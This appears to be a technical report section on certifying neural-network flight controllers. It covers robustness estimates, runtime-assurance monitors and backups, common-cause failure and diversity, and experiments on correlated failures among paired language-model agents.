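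RoMA makes many randomly perturbed copies of one image and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA estimates the probability of a wrong answer from the tail of the fitted distribution. gRoMA repeats this for many images and averages the results.

The fitted curve makes small probabilities seem attainable. For a normal distribution, $10^{-9}$ lies six standard deviations from the mean, while the largest of 1,000 samples is usually little more than three away. Levy and Perl check the fit with a standard test of normality, but this mostly tests the middle of the distribution, where the samples are. If one disturbance in 10,000 triggers a separate kind of error, 1,000 samples will probably miss it, as with the rare unusual landings in the automatic-landing example.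 The scores can then look normal, and the tool can report $10^{-9}$ when the true probability is $10^{-4}$. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so their method can certify an unsafe system.

In a comparison with exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA was reportedly within 1% of the true probability and much faster. This accuracy is useful for estimating whether a network is right 94% or 95% of the time, but it is too coarse to verify a failure probability of $10^{-9}$, because the error could be up to one percentage point, which is ten million times larger.

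The averaging has its own problem. gRoMA allows for the limited number of images with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the true average exceeds the measured one by a margin $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. For confidence $1-\alpha$, the number of images is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}.$$

Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for a limit of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the figure. It is $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second. The zero-failure bound needs 4.6 billion trials for the same limit. Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more because its sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, and because it doesn't account for failures being rare.

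gRoMA also tests only images that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance, so its estimate excludes pedestrians whom the network misses in clean photographs. The estimate is a probability per disturbed image, whereas the limit is per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if one wrong image were enough to cause a failure, the limit per image would be about $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$.

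Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with an automatic emergency brake for cars. They set a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, each weighted by how often the car encounters it. The weighting is sensible and resembles what an aviation applicant would do. However, the case study contains no measured failure rate. It describes what would happen if the brake did or didn't meet the limit. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work.

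### What each kind of evidence can support alone

The smallest non-zero failure probability that any of these studies rigorously bounds for a learned controller is 0.0268 per encounter, from Katz and colleagues' simplified model. Their full model gives 0.0437 when both aircraft are climbing. The newer work has not produced a lower figure, because Salako and Muhammad's results concern software in general and Levy and Perl report no measured bound for a controller.

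The table gives the strictest class that each kind of evidence could plausibly support by itself for the approach controller. These are judgements, and an authority might be stricter.

| Evidence | Strictest class alone | What stops it there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real test approaches | Major | 300,000 clean approaches take years, and 30 million take centuries |
| Simulated approaches, including rare-event methods | Major | Nobody can check the simulator against reality in conditions rarer than the real tests contain |
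| Conformal prediction | Major | It needs as many approaches as ordinary testing |
| Clean tests with prior confidence | Major; in principle catastrophic | A network's development records don't justify the prior |
| Network verification with a model of the aircraft | None so far; in principle catastrophic for networks with few inputs | The bounds are still loose, and the model's rare events need their own evidence |
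| Barrier bounds | As strict as the evidence for the noise model | The result depends on the tails of that model |
| Levy and Perl's certificate | Minor at most | The fitted tail is unchecked beyond the samples, and the Hoeffding margin shrinks slowly |

Even for the minor class, the last method needs 2.3 million images to reach a Hoeffding margin of $10^{-3}$ at 99% confidence, and the applicant would still have to convert the result into a rate per hour.

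For a reactor protection function, by contrast, testing alone can in principle demonstrate the failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per demand that regulators might accept from software. For the approach controller, the most promising combination is probably a proof that covers the network's commands, test flights that check the model behind the proof, and enough approaches flown without failure to catch what both missed. That evidence could support the limit of one recovered excursion in 100,000 approaches. It would still fall short of the catastrophic limit by a factor of 10,000, which the applicant would have to make up with a monitor and a backup controller.

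## Dividing the target between controller, monitor and backup

The evidence for the approach controller falls short of the catastrophic limit by a factor of 10,000, and a design called runtime assurance can make up the difference. A monitor checks the aircraft's state, or each command before it takes effect, and if necessary switches to a simpler backup controller while the backup can still keep the aircraft inside the hard limit. The learned controller can then be wrong fairly often, as long as the monitor detects its errors and the backup works.

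### One cycle, step by step

In the approach example, the cycle repeats every second:

1. Sensors report the aircraft's position and speed. Software discards impossible readings and checks that the others fit together and fit the way an aircraft can move.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor calculates where the aircraft could be a second later if it obeyed, in the worst wind that the design allows for.
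4. If the backup could recover from all of those positions, a switch passes the command on. Otherwise the switch blocks it and connects the backup.
5. The backup stops the drift, then returns the aircraft to the path or climbs away. The monitor may later give control back to the learned controller.

Step 4 depends on the set of recoverable states, $R$. It contains every state from which the backup can keep the aircraft within 40 m of the path for the rest of the approach, whatever the permitted wind does. If $x$ is the current state, $u$ the proposed command, $w$ the wind and $f$ the rule that gives the next state, the monitor passes $u$ only if

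$$f(x, u, w) \in R \quad \text{for every permitted } w.$$

An aircraft that starts in $R$ stays within the hard limit, because either the command keeps it in $R$ or the backup takes over from a state in $R$. This holds whatever the network outputs, even random numbers, provided that the monitor has the correct value of $x$, the wind stays within its limits and the backup flies as well as its model.

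### Why the switch must come early

$R$ is smaller than the region inside the hard limit. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum permitted distance from its leader, and so has not broken the limit, but is closing too fast for any controller to avoid a collision.

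For the approach, let $y$ be the distance from the path and $v$ the outward speed. Let $d$ be the delay before the backup's commands take effect, and $a$ the rate at which the backup can slow the drift. The state is recoverable if

$$y + vd + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le 40 \text{ m}.$$

With a delay of two seconds for sensing, switching and moving the control surfaces, and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the latest point for a takeover is:

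| Outward speed | Distance covered during the delay | Distance covered while stopping | Latest takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 m/s | 5 m | 1.25 m | 33.75 m from the path |
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 5 m | 25 m |
| 7.5 m/s | 15 m | 11.25 m | 13.75 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 20 m | On the path itself |

With the backup that cut the longest recovery deadline to two steps, the aircraft needs 15 m to stop at the example's fastest drift of 5 m/s. It covers most of that distance during the delay, so halving the delay would shorten the stop by 5 m, while doubling the braking would shorten it by only 2.5 m. A monitor that acted only once the aircraft reached 40 m would always be too late.

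### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the design to 1998, when Seto and colleagues described it for control systems as the Simplex architecture. A simpler controller that engineers can fully check protects one that performs well, which Sha summarised in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the idea runtime assurance in 2013.

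The standards organisation ASTM turned it into a standard for drones, F3269, in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). ASTM replaced this with a second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which it lists as active. The committee still had drones in mind, but the new edition allows for use on crewed aircraft.

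ASTM F3269 has a boundary that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside it. These correspond to the 40 m limit and the takeover point. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, the whole arrangement has failed, whichever component was at fault. If the backup holds the aircraft between the threshold and the boundary indefinitely, the standard counts that as safe operation. The designer must account for the full recovery time, starting from the sensor reading, but the standard sets no recovery deadline or probability. A claim such as (p, δ, k)-satisfaction would have to add both.

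The designer must also work out where the protection applies. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and $D_B$ the set in which at least one backup can keep the aircraft safe, the protection covers only

$$D_M \cap D_B.$$

Suppose the monitor needs a satellite signal and the backup can handle crosswinds up to 20 knots. The aircraft may then use the learned controller only when it has the signal and the crosswind is no more than 20 knots. Nagarajan and colleagues let designers either build another monitor or backup to cover the remaining conditions, or prohibit operation in them.

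### Filtering commands in a planned flight test

A switch discards the whole command, even one that is nearly safe. A filter changes the command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues describe one for a planned test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. The filter solves

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{network}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x, u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

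Here $h$ measures how far the aircraft is inside the recoverable set and equals zero at the edge. Its rate of change is $\dot h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly when the aircraft is far inside the set but prevents it from falling at the edge.

If the approach controller could set its outward speed directly, a simple version of the filter would use $h = 40 - y$ and $\alpha(h) = 0.2h$. It would then limit outward speed to 6 m/s at 10 m from the path, 2 m/s at 30 m, and zero at 40 m. The 6 m/s limit would not restrict the controller in this example.

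The hazard analysis covered cases where a component creates a hazard by giving a command in the wrong situation, failing to give a command, giving it too early or too late, or continuing it for too long or too short a time. For a monitor, these include false takeovers as well as missed ones.

In Have Leash, automatic safety trips and a safety pilot would back up the filter. The trips would disconnect both the network and the filter if the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions, and the pilot could take control at any time. The aircraft would fly only in daylight and clear weather, and the leader could at first be a computer simulation. The analysis produced safety requirements for a test that had not yet happened, so it gives no failure rates.

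### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The best evidence that automatic takeover works in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which prevents American fighters from flying into the ground. ASTM uses such a system as an example of runtime assurance. The pilot, like the learned controller in the approach example, is the part whose behaviour nobody can guarantee.

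Skoog's *ACAT/FRRP Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* describes how the software continually predicts what would happen if it started a recovery. It models the delay, then a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, then a straight climb, and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. This comparison tests whether the aircraft's state is recoverable, and the software takes over at the last moment when the recovery would still clear the ground.

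Test crews measured their margin in seconds, because a given height leaves much less time in a steep, fast dive than in a shallow one. They began with at least four seconds and worked down to 1.5. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Skoog as saying that a pilot who overrode the system for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of extra feet of altitude.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that it also saved three F-22s. Popular Science describes two cases in which the pilot lost consciousness and the software took over, at about 790 m and 1,200 m above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up.

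These cases show that automatic recovery can work, but they give no failure rate, because nobody has compared them with a count of failed recoveries. Skoog counts more than 2,500 automatic recoveries during 22 years of research flights, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 in tests for a later F-16 programme. If 2,500 independent and representative recoveries had all succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about one in 800. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain, so one in 50 would still occur.

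The record is also least relevant where the approach controller operates. A ground-collision avoidance system has to let the aircraft land, so designers may switch it off when the landing gear is down.

### Correcting a network's known errors

When a task has a complete list of correct answers, designers can find every error a network makes before the aircraft flies. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for simplified versions of the tables behind the ACAS X collision-avoidance systems. They trained networks to imitate the tables, compared the networks' outputs with every entry, and stored the correct command wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the computer looks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if there is none.

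| | Turning commands | Climb and descent commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections (calculated from the rows above) | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

(A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte. Christensen and colleagues put the memory needed for a system that uses only tables at 4,096 MiB or more.)

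The combined system agrees with the table at every entry, so the applicant needs no failure probability for the network. But real encounters fall between entries, and the system rounds each one to the nearest entry, whereas a lookup in the original tables blends neighbouring entries. In the turning tables, the 41 bearings are about 9 degrees apart on average, so an applicant would still have to show that the rounding is safe. The system also reproduces any mistake in the table.

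Christensen and colleagues call their tables a reduced stand-in for the real ones. They estimate that the full-scale tables would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of the turning system, instead of 53,792. The method cannot protect a camera-based approach controller, because nobody has a table that lists the right command for every possible image.

### The sum for the approach controller

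Suppose the approach controller causes $E$ excursions per flight hour, the monitor misses a share $m$ of them, and the backup fails in a share $b$ of takeovers. If these failures are independent,

$$\text{unrecovered excursions per hour} = E\,[m + (1 - m)\,b] \approx E\,(m + b).$$

The shares for the monitor and the backup are added because either failure is enough to prevent recovery. Multiplying all three numbers would give a far smaller result, but would describe a design in which the monitor and the backup could each save the aircraft alone. The sum also leaves out the chance that the learned controller returns by itself.

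| Excursions per hour | Missed detections | Backup failures | Unrecovered excursions per hour | Compared with the $10^{-9}$ limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{-3}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-9}$ | Just meets it |
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1,100 times too high |
| $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 11 times too high |
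| $10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-9}$ | Just meets it |

The second row uses modest values that a designer might realistically demonstrate. These values give about 26 unrecovered excursions over the hypothetical fleet's 24 million approaches. A perfect monitor would barely help, because the backup alone accounts for $10^{-6}$ per hour.

The numbers in the first row meet the limit, but the evidence to support them would be very hard to collect. Showing $5 \times 10^{-7}$ at 95% confidence takes six million failure-free trials each for the monitor and the backup. Excursions at $10^{-3}$ per hour, even if recovered, are a hundred times more frequent than is allowed for major events, so the applicant would have to show that they are minor.

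The last row is the most promising. It assumes at most one excursion in 100,000 approaches, a limit that testing and proof might support, and the monitor and the backup then each need about 60,000 failure-free trials. Reducing excursions a hundredfold reduces the number of trials each needs by the same factor.

All four results assume that the monitor and the backup are as reliable during an excursion as at any other time. A shared cause, such as glare that affects both the network and the monitor, could make the true rate far higher.

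### False takeovers and the harm they can do

A monitor can also take control when nothing is wrong. If these false takeovers happen at rate $F$ per hour, and a backup failure is as dangerous during them as during a necessary takeover, they add $F \times b$ to the total. With one false takeover in 100 approaches and the first row's backup, the addition is $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, five times the whole limit. Keeping it to a tenth of the limit would allow only one false takeover in 5,000 approaches. An earlier trigger gives the backup more room but causes more false takeovers, which limits how early the designer can set it.

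Operators often ignore or disable warning systems that interrupt them too much, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), an FAA-sponsored proposal that is not FAA policy. Lyons, Ho and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" in a study of test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS.

For light aeroplanes, LeClair and colleagues propose these limits per flight hour:

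| Event | Proposed limit |
| --- | --- |
| Unnecessary but harmless takeover in cruise | $10^{-3}$ |
| Attempted recovery that fails to clear the terrain | $10^{-3}$ |
| Mistaken takeover that creates a risk of collision | $10^{-4}$ near airports, $10^{-5}$ en route |

These limits are far looser than $10^{-9}$. LeClair and colleagues justify them with a risk ratio, which compares collisions with and without the system:

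$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{not preventable} + \text{not prevented} + \text{caused by the system}}{\text{collisions without the system}}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that the system saves more aircraft than it destroys. This is a good argument for Auto GCAS, because the pilot was already about to hit the ground. It does not apply to the approach controller, because the applicant created the danger by installing the network, and the monitor and backup exist to contain that danger.

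The same difference affects the designer's priorities. For Auto GCAS, Skoog puts doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. Preventing collisions can come last because a missed save leaves the pilot no worse off than without the system. For the approach monitor, missed takeovers matter as much as harmful ones, because missing an excursion may lead to a crash caused by the network.

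Backup manoeuvres introduce new hazards. A climb away from the runway could take the aircraft towards other traffic, and MCAS on the 737 MAX showed that an automatic safety function can cause a crash. LeClair and colleagues reduce this risk by sending the recovery command through the ordinary autopilot, which restricts how sharply the aircraft manoeuvres. Their 61 hours of flight tests were far too few to check their proposed limits, and they call for large numbers of simulated flights.

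Frequent switching is another problem. If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the aircraft is back inside the threshold, the same error may push it straight out again. ASTM advises designers to prevent this and requires them to avoid harmful jolts at each switch. For the approach, the simplest solution is to leave the backup in control until the aircraft has landed or climbed away.

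### What the monitor cannot sense and the backup cannot do

If the monitor's position estimate may be wrong by up to $e$ metres, the takeover must come $e$ metres earlier, so at the fastest drift the latest takeover moves from 25 m to $25 - e$ m. Satellite guidance for a Category I approach can be off by up to 40 m horizontally without triggering a warning. The error is normally much smaller, but only the 40 m limit is guaranteed. That guidance alone could not support this monitor, because 40 m exceeds the 25 m available.

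Other limits are even harder to sense. A monitor can compare a position with a number, but to check whether a vehicle is on the runway, it would need to interpret images, the kind of task the designer chose a network for.

The backup also needs a safe state that it can reach. A reactor can shut down. A German cargo drone that Nagarajan and colleagues describe ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, before it can fly over people. An airliner on approach can climb away, but only while it has enough fuel and engine power. If every runway within range is in fog and only the network can locate one, climbing away just delays a landing that still depends on the network. A certificate would therefore have to require enough fuel to reach an airport where the aircraft can land without the network.

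### How much assurance each component needs

The components that contain the learned controller need the same development assurance that its function would otherwise have needed, according to Nagarajan and colleagues. For a function whose failure is catastrophic, that is level A. (LeClair and colleagues arrive at level C for their system, because they class its worst failure as hazardous and the rules for light single-engine aeroplanes are less strict.)

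| Component | Assurance level for the approach | What its failure figure must include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned controller | Possibly C, if the other components are independent of it | Excursions in all permitted conditions |
| Sensor checks | A | Wrong readings that look plausible |
| Monitor | A | Faults, and excursions that it cannot recognise |
| Switch | A | Sticking in either position |
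| Backup | A | Faults, and winds or speeds beyond its ability |

Level A is realistic for a short monitor and a simple backup, because engineers can write down the requirements for both and trace them to the code. The numbers in the sum cannot come from the assurance level, so the applicant must get them from hardware data, sensor measurements and tests of complete takeovers.

ASTM intends to let developers upgrade the learned controller after certification with few changes to the approval. This fits the argument from recoverable states, which requires no assumptions about the network, but not the sum, because retraining can change the excursion rate. If a new version caused ten times as many excursions, the unrecovered rate would also rise tenfold, even with the same monitor and backup.

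## Checking the independence assumptions

The calculation for the approach controller multiplies the excursion rate by the chance that the monitor or the backup fails. It gets that chance by adding the two components' separate failure probabilities. This is safe even if their failures are dependent, because the chance that at least one fails never exceeds the sum. But the multiplication is correct only if the monitor and the backup are as reliable during excursions as they were in the tests that produced their failure figures.

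### Which way the error runs

Suppose two components fail with probabilities $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = ab + c, \qquad \Pr(\text{both work}) = (1-a)(1-b) + c.$$

Here $c$ is the covariance, which measures how much the two components tend to fail together. It is zero if they are independent and positive if a failure of one makes a failure of the other more likely. The same $c$ appears in both formulas because the chance that both work is $1 - a - b$ plus the chance that both fail.

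Take two components that each fail once in 100 uses, with a covariance of 0.0009:

| | Independent | Covariance 0.0009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both fail | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Both work | 98.01% | 98.1% |
| At least one fails | 1.99% | 1.9% |

If the second component is a backup for the first, the system fails only when both do, and assuming independence makes the calculated failure probability ten times too low. If the system needs both components, it fails when either does, and the calculated probability is slightly too high. Assuming independence when failures are positively dependent therefore greatly understates the risk for backups and slightly overstates it for components in series.

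The approach design contains both arrangements. The monitor and the backup are in series because recovery needs both. Together they protect against failures of the learned controller, so the dangerous dependence is between the controller and either safeguard.

### The series bound in the contract paper

Bhardwaj also derives a bound for chains of agents, in which each agent passes its work to the next and the chain succeeds only if every agent and every handoff succeeds. The bound is the product of their success probabilities. Bhardwaj warns that it "becomes optimistic" when two agents run on the same language model, because their failures may be correlated.

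The covariance identity shows that if a shared model makes two agents fail on the same tasks, the chain completes more often than the product of their success rates suggests, because the agents also succeed on the same tasks. The product overestimates the completion rate only if the agents tend to fail on different tasks, for example if one struggles with long documents and the other with short ones.

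In Bhardwaj's example of a chain, assuming independence can overstate the success rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. Five agents each succeed 95% of the time and the four handoffs between them each succeed 98% of the time, so the product is 71.4%. The chain's success rate would be lowest, at 67%, if no two failures ever coincided, and highest, at 95%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible.

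The warning does apply when one agent reviews another's work. The reviewer is a backup, and if it shares a model with the agent it reviews, it is likely to miss the errors it should catch. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) corrects the earlier remark and separates the two cases. Some of the confusion remains in the paper's registered hypotheses, one of which calls the product "anti-conservative" while predicting that real chains will do better than the product.

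### Recovery from the violations that actually occur

The recovery bound in the contract paper does not require violation and recovery to be independent, although its proof assumes they are in order to multiply their probabilities. Bhardwaj defines the recovery rate as the probability of recovery given a violation, so it can be multiplied by the probability of a violation without that assumption. The bound also holds even if violations come in clusters.

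The difficulty is then in measuring the recovery rate. Suppose a developer pushes the simulated aircraft off its path with gusts, and the controller recovers in time in 95% of cases. In service, half the violations come from gusts and half from glare, from which the controller never recovers, so the true recovery rate is 47.5%. For a 100-step session with a 1% chance of violation at each step, the guaranteed chance of no unrecovered violation falls from 95% to 47.5%.

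Independence is especially doubtful when the same network attempts the recovery. In Bhardwaj's tests, the software asked the model that had broken a constraint to correct its own reply. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, three attempts will all fail for only one violation in 8,000. But if half the failures have a cause that persists through every attempt, as glare might, at least one violation in 40 remains unrecovered, which is 200 times as many.

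Bhardwaj's software allows for this with fallback chains, in which each recovery method takes over when the previous one has used up its attempts. The last resorts are to call a human or end the session. These don't rely on the model's judgement, so they are more useful than another attempt by the model. The equivalent for an aircraft is a backup controller that does not use the network or its camera.

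### What aviation counts as one failure

In its circular, the FAA defines a single failure to include any group of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. No single failure may be catastrophic. If the learned controller and its monitor depend on one camera, losing or misreading that camera counts as one failure, and the design breaks this rule however low the calculated probability of that failure.

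The circular also says that no common cause may affect both a component and the provisions that contain its failure. Its list of possible causes includes loss of power, local fires, leaking fluids, overheating, events outside the aircraft, the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems, and errors in requirements, design, manufacturing and maintenance. So even if the FAA treats a network's wrong output as an error, the applicant has to assess whether that error could defeat the network and its safeguard together. This weakens any argument that wrong outputs fall outside the single-failure rule because they are errors.

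Applicants search for shared causes of failure in three ways. A zonal safety analysis examines equipment installed in the same part of the aircraft, and a particular risk analysis examines threats such as a bird strike or a burst tyre. A common-mode analysis checks whether events are independent where the fault tree multiplies their probabilities. It should include faults that seem unlikely, such as the FAA's example of an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can keep the monitor from detecting a problem.

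Physical separation deals with most items on the list but not with shared design errors. Two identical networks have the same design errors even when they run on computers in different bays.

### Nuclear diversity rules and the beta factor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumes that a shared software fault will occur. Under a policy it adopted in 1993, the applicant repeats the analysis of each accident as if one fault had disabled all channels of the digital protection system, using realistic rather than worst-case assumptions. If the fault would disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse means of performing that function or another function that protects the plant, with a documented reason why the same fault is unlikely to affect that means. In 2023 the NRC also began to accept arguments based on calculated risk.

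Guidance written for the NRC in 1994 distinguishes diversity in design, equipment, function, people, signals and software, and these categories are also useful for learned controllers. Two networks trained by different teams have diversity in people and perhaps in software, but not in signals if both use camera images. A monitor that measures position by radio would add signal diversity.

Diversity rules don't produce a number, so engineers often add the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced for reactor studies in the 1970s. It assumes that a fixed share $\beta$ of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all channels at once. For two channels that each fail with probability $q$,

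$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2.$$

With $q = 10^{-4}$ the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both channels fail |
| --- | --- |
| None | $10^{-8}$ |
| 1% | $10^{-6}$ |
| 5% | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| All | $10^{-4}$ |

If 5% of failures are shared, the pair is 500 times more likely to fail than if all failures were independent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared failures, so adding a third channel would barely help. In the earlier example of two-out-of-four voting, where each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, a 5% share raises the calculated failure probability from $4 \times 10^{-9}$ to about $5 \times 10^{-5}$. That is five times the lowest failure probability that British inspectors generally accept as a claim, even for simple systems.

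For relays and sensors, engineers estimate $\beta$ from plant records or from checklists that assign a lower value for separation and diversity, and it is typically a few per cent. These figures would be meaningless for a pair of networks. Two identical networks with the same input share every wrong output, so $\beta$ is 1. For two different networks there are no comparable records, and $\beta$ would change with the weather and the runway.

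### Why separately built versions fail together

An applicant could try to avoid shared errors by having two teams build separate controllers without sharing any code. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why even this does not make failures independent. The survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) treats their model as the starting point for later work.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a version, chosen at random from all those that teams might have built, fails in situation $x$. Some situations are harder than others, so $\theta$ varies. If two teams work independently, both versions fail in situation $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all situations,

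$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second term cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every situation is equally hard. The teams had no contact and did nothing wrong, but their versions still fail together because the same situations are difficult for both.

In each row below, a version fails on one approach in 1,000 overall:

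| Where the failures occur | Both versions fail | Compared with independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 0.1% chance on every approach | $10^{-6}$ | The same |
| A 10% chance on the 1% of approaches with glare | $10^{-4}$ | 100 times higher |
| Certain failure on 0.1% of approaches | $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 times higher |

In the last row, the second version adds nothing.

Littlewood and Miller replied in 1989 that the teams need not use the same method. If method A has difficulty $\theta_A$ and method B has difficulty $\theta_B$, then

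$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

and this covariance can be negative. Suppose a camera-based controller fails on 10% of approaches with glare, and one that follows a radio beam fails on 10% of approaches on which something distorts the beam. Each condition affects 1% of approaches. If glare and distortion occur independently, both controllers fail once in a million approaches, as independence predicts. If the two conditions never occur together, both controllers never fail on the same approach, which is better than independence.

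*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies this model to image-recognition networks. It gives three conditions for reducing shared failures: the design choices are logically unrelated, their failures have different causes, and neither method is better overall. It goes too far in concluding that methods with different difficulties will have negatively correlated failures. This is possible but not guaranteed, because two methods can differ in many ways and still both perform poorly in fog.

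Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. Suppose the second channel is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Whether it does is a fixed fact about the channel and doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so it cannot coincide with hard situations. Hence

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \le \Pr(\text{first fails}) \times \Pr(\text{second is imperfect}).$$

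This suits a short monitor that engineers can fully check. If one approach in 100,000 has an excursion and the assessor is 99% confident that the monitor's logic is perfect, faults in that logic lead to at most $10^{-7}$ missed excursions per hour. The assessor would have to be 99.995% confident to reduce that bound to half the catastrophic limit. The argument also requires that doubts about the two channels do not share a source, such as one mistaken requirement. Even a monitor with perfect logic can miss an excursion if its position reading is false.

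### Experiments with independently written programs

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence system, without working together. The programs processed a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and as many as eight failed together on a few inputs.

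Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed the method of writing several versions of one program, and his colleagues argued that the students had worked without the strict specification, isolation and testing that the method requires. Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had not claimed that several versions were no better than one. Their answer is convincing on the question of independence. Stricter development would probably have removed some of the shared faults, but an applicant who multiplies probabilities needs evidence that it removed nearly all of them.

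*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents instead of students. It tested 48 versions, which differed in the language model, the software around it or the programming language, also on a million inputs. Most versions never failed, but 429 inputs made two or more versions fail, 3.7 times the 115 expected under independence. The shared failures in 1986 were evidently not just a result of using students.

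Diversity can still be useful when channels don't fail independently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) summarises experiments on conventional software in which diversity often brought significant gains, though usually much smaller ones than independence would give. It adds that the effect depends on whether the channels fail in the same way. Comparing two channels reveals a fault if they steer in different directions, but not if both steer 15 m to the left.

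### 18,000 missions by pairs of language agents

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how much a shared model matters. In each mission, one agent handled a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and passed its result to a second agent. Ordinary code, not a model, checked whether each agent had broken a hard constraint. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, and the second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a Google model. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance.

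| 6,000 missions per column | Same model | Same vendor, different model | Different vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents failed | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only the first failed | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second failed | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither failed | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Both failed, as a share of missions with any failure | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Both failed, as a share of all missions | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
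| The same share if failures were independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |

The first column also confirms the covariance identity. Both agents failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected under independence, and both succeeded on 59.7%, compared with 38.1%. Both increases are about 21.6 percentage points.

Changing the model clearly reduced the association, but changing the vendor as well made no reliable difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The percentage overlap is lower for two models from one vendor than for two from different vendors because the smaller model often failed alone, which lowers the percentage without making its other failures any more independent. On the log odds ratio, which allows for different failure rates, the two columns do not differ significantly. These results contradict both of the contract paper's claims, that separate instances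 of a model satisfy the independence condition and that models from different providers do.

In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can cause the second's, which would produce joint failures even without shared weaknesses. To check this, the researchers also ran agents side by side, without letting them see each other's work, and found the same pattern. In one of these designs, two Mistral agents stayed the same while the third agent changed, and the overlap between the two Mistral agents remained between 83% and 85%.

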